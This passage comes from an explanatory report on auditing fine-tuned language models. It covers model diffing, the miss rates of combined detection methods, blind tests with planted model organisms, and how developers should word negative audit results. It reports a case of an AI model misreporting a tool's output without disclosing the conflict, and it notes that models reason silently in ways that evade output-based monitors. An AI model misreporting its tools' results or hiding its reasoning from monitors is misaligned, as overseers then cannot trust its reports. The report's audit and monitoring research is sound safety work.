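| | Second method detects it | Second method misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Diff detects it** | 40 | 5 |
| **Diff misses it** | 5 | 10 |

Each method misses 15 organisms, or 25%. If their misses were independent, they would miss about four of the same organisms. They share ten misses, so the second method misses 67% of the changes that the diff missed. The pair's miss rate is 17%, with an upper limit of about 27% at 95% confidence. The limit for either method alone is about 36%, so adding the second method helps, but far less than it would if the misses were independent.

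If both methods detect every organism, the test can't show whether they tend to miss the same ones. With ten organisms, the upper limit on the miss rate is 26% for each method and also for the pair. Multiplying the two limits to get 7% would assume that the methods' misses are independent, which is what the developer needs to show. Establishing a 7% limit directly requires testing 42 independent organisms and finding none that both methods miss.

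If the second method takes a lot of resources, the developer can estimate $m_{2|1}$ by running it only on the organisms that the diff missed, mixed with enough harmless controls that the inspectors cannot guess which are which.

Methods that share a tool can also miss the same behaviour. In the study by Kempf and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash helped write the hypotheses for both methods and judged all of them. Its judgements of the gender assumption were inconsistent. It classed one response as assuming a female user because the response gave advice "especially for women", but classed another with the same phrase as neutral. A developer should use different graders and prompts for each method where possible, and include organisms whose behaviour rarely appears on ordinary prompts.

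### How developers use diffs now

Anthropic's best-known use of diffing on a commercial model was to track evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says that work influenced his team's change of direction.

The negative result for Claude Opus 4.6 was one part of a wider audit. Automated behavioural tests showed that the model sometimes misreported a tool's output. In one case, a tool rigged to give a wrong answer returned 492, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. Natural-language readings suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer, and a separate analysis of its latents supported this.

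This doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement that its diff showed nothing particularly concerning, because the behaviour may not have come from the training stages the diff covered. But it would be wrong to read that statement as a claim about the whole model.

The readings also led Anthropic to a fault in the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The readings suggested that the model persistently represented the user's first language as Russian. Researchers then looked for and found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had been left in the original language.

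On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work. The team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Showing that fine-tuning caused no harmful change of any kind would have required a full explanation.

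However, one of Lindsey's reasons makes internal evidence more valuable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so methods that read only a model's outputs may catch less. Lindsey says that tools for translating activations into text are now the basis of monitors in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

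Developers also revise their conclusions after new evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It cites greater uncertainty after incidents involving the behaviour of Anthropic's models in cybersecurity evaluations.

OpenAI describes three main ways of measuring alignment: fixed evaluations, observation of models during training and use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. All three study behaviour, and the company says they provide stronger evidence together than separately. It likewise argues in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that having several layers of protection makes it less dependent on any one of them. Both arguments hold only to the extent that the methods or layers fail in different cases.

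On November 16, 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its models with access to internal resources, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire will analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Apollo Research will examine four claims, including that training did not incentivise models to subvert their developers' intentions.

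Apollo's claim is close to a change premise, but Apollo will test it with much more evidence than a diff, including checkpoints, training data, evaluation results and records of flagged behaviour. Apollo also plans to publish the questions it could not assess, and a report on a negative diff should do the same.

### Three ways to word the conclusion

Suppose a developer has diffed an update to a chatbot, looking for increased sycophancy, and found none. The strongest wording might be:

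> Model diffing shows that the update introduced no harmful changes.

To support the claim that fine-tuning caused no harmful change, a developer would have to disclose a complete list of possible harms, a bound that holds on every input, and proof that nothing harmful remains in the reconstruction error or the unread latents. No developer can do that for a large language model, so developers should not make the claim. A developer that has made it should withdraw it if anyone finds a harmful behaviour that the earlier model lacked.

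A more cautious version is:

> We compared the two versions using model diffing and found no sign of increased sycophancy.

This may be true, but it would also be true if the procedure could never detect sycophancy. The phrase "no known differences" in the EU's Code of Practice has the same problem. The developer should disclose the checkpoints, texts and layers used, the share left out, how many changed latents the inspectors read, and how many they could explain. It should also report a measured miss rate or say that nobody has measured it. The developer should withdraw the sentence if the released model differs from the version in the diff, or if a latent that an inspector cleared turns out to increase sycophancy.

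With blind tests of the kind described earlier, the developer could write:

> We used a million of last month's conversations to compare the release version with the version released on 1 March. Neither the diff nor our behavioural test showed that the release version endorses users' false beliefs more often. To check the methods, we built 59 model organisms, each with a different recipe, that endorse false beliefs one to three percentage points more often. In blind trials, the two methods together caught all 59 and flagged 1 of 20 harmless controls. With 95% confidence, the combined methods miss at most 5% of changes like these. This result does not cover other harms, secret triggers, or anything the 1 March version already did.

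One false alarm in 20 controls puts the upper limit on the false alarm rate at 22%. Even if the false alarm rate and the miss rate are both at their upper limits, the negative result divides the odds of such a change by about 16, which lowers a 5% probability to about 0.3%.

This version needs all the disclosures from the second, along with:

- how the developer made each organism, how strongly it showed the behaviour, and how visible the planted change was in its activations
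- the results of any earlier rounds that the procedure failed
- what each method detected separately, and which prompts, graders and inspectors they shared
- the rates that the behavioural test measured for both versions, with their margins of error.

The developer should withdraw the conclusion completely if there is evidence from real use that the rate has risen by more than a point, if the model is fine-tuned again before release, or if it turns out that inspectors recognised the organisms by a flaw that real updates don't have. If users' conversations become very different from last month's, the developer should repeat the comparison on new ones.

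Other findings only require the developer to update the reported numbers. If both methods miss the next organism of the same kind, the upper limit on their miss rate rises from 5% to about 8%, and the developer should publish the higher figure.

### Is a partial diff worth having?

Supporters of diffing emphasise that it can find things nobody was looking for. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that sparse autoencoders may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken's unexpected copyright latent is a good example of such a discovery. They add that missing a real difference in a safety audit is worse than flagging too many, so false positives are acceptable if they come with finding more real differences.

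Critics worry that a clean diff creates the false confidence that Barez and colleagues warn about. Kempf and colleagues similarly say that the methods they compared are useful for checks before release but haven't been tested thoroughly enough to use as standalone audits.

The value of a diff depends on what the developer does when it finds no harmful change. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of harmful changes, a diff misses 40%, and the two are independent. Together they miss 8%, compared with 20% for the tests alone. But if the developer responds to a clean diff by skipping so many tests that the remaining ones miss 60%, the tests and diff together miss 24%, which is worse than running the full tests with no diff. A developer can avoid this by setting the test plan before anyone sees the diff, and changing it in response to the diff only by adding tests.
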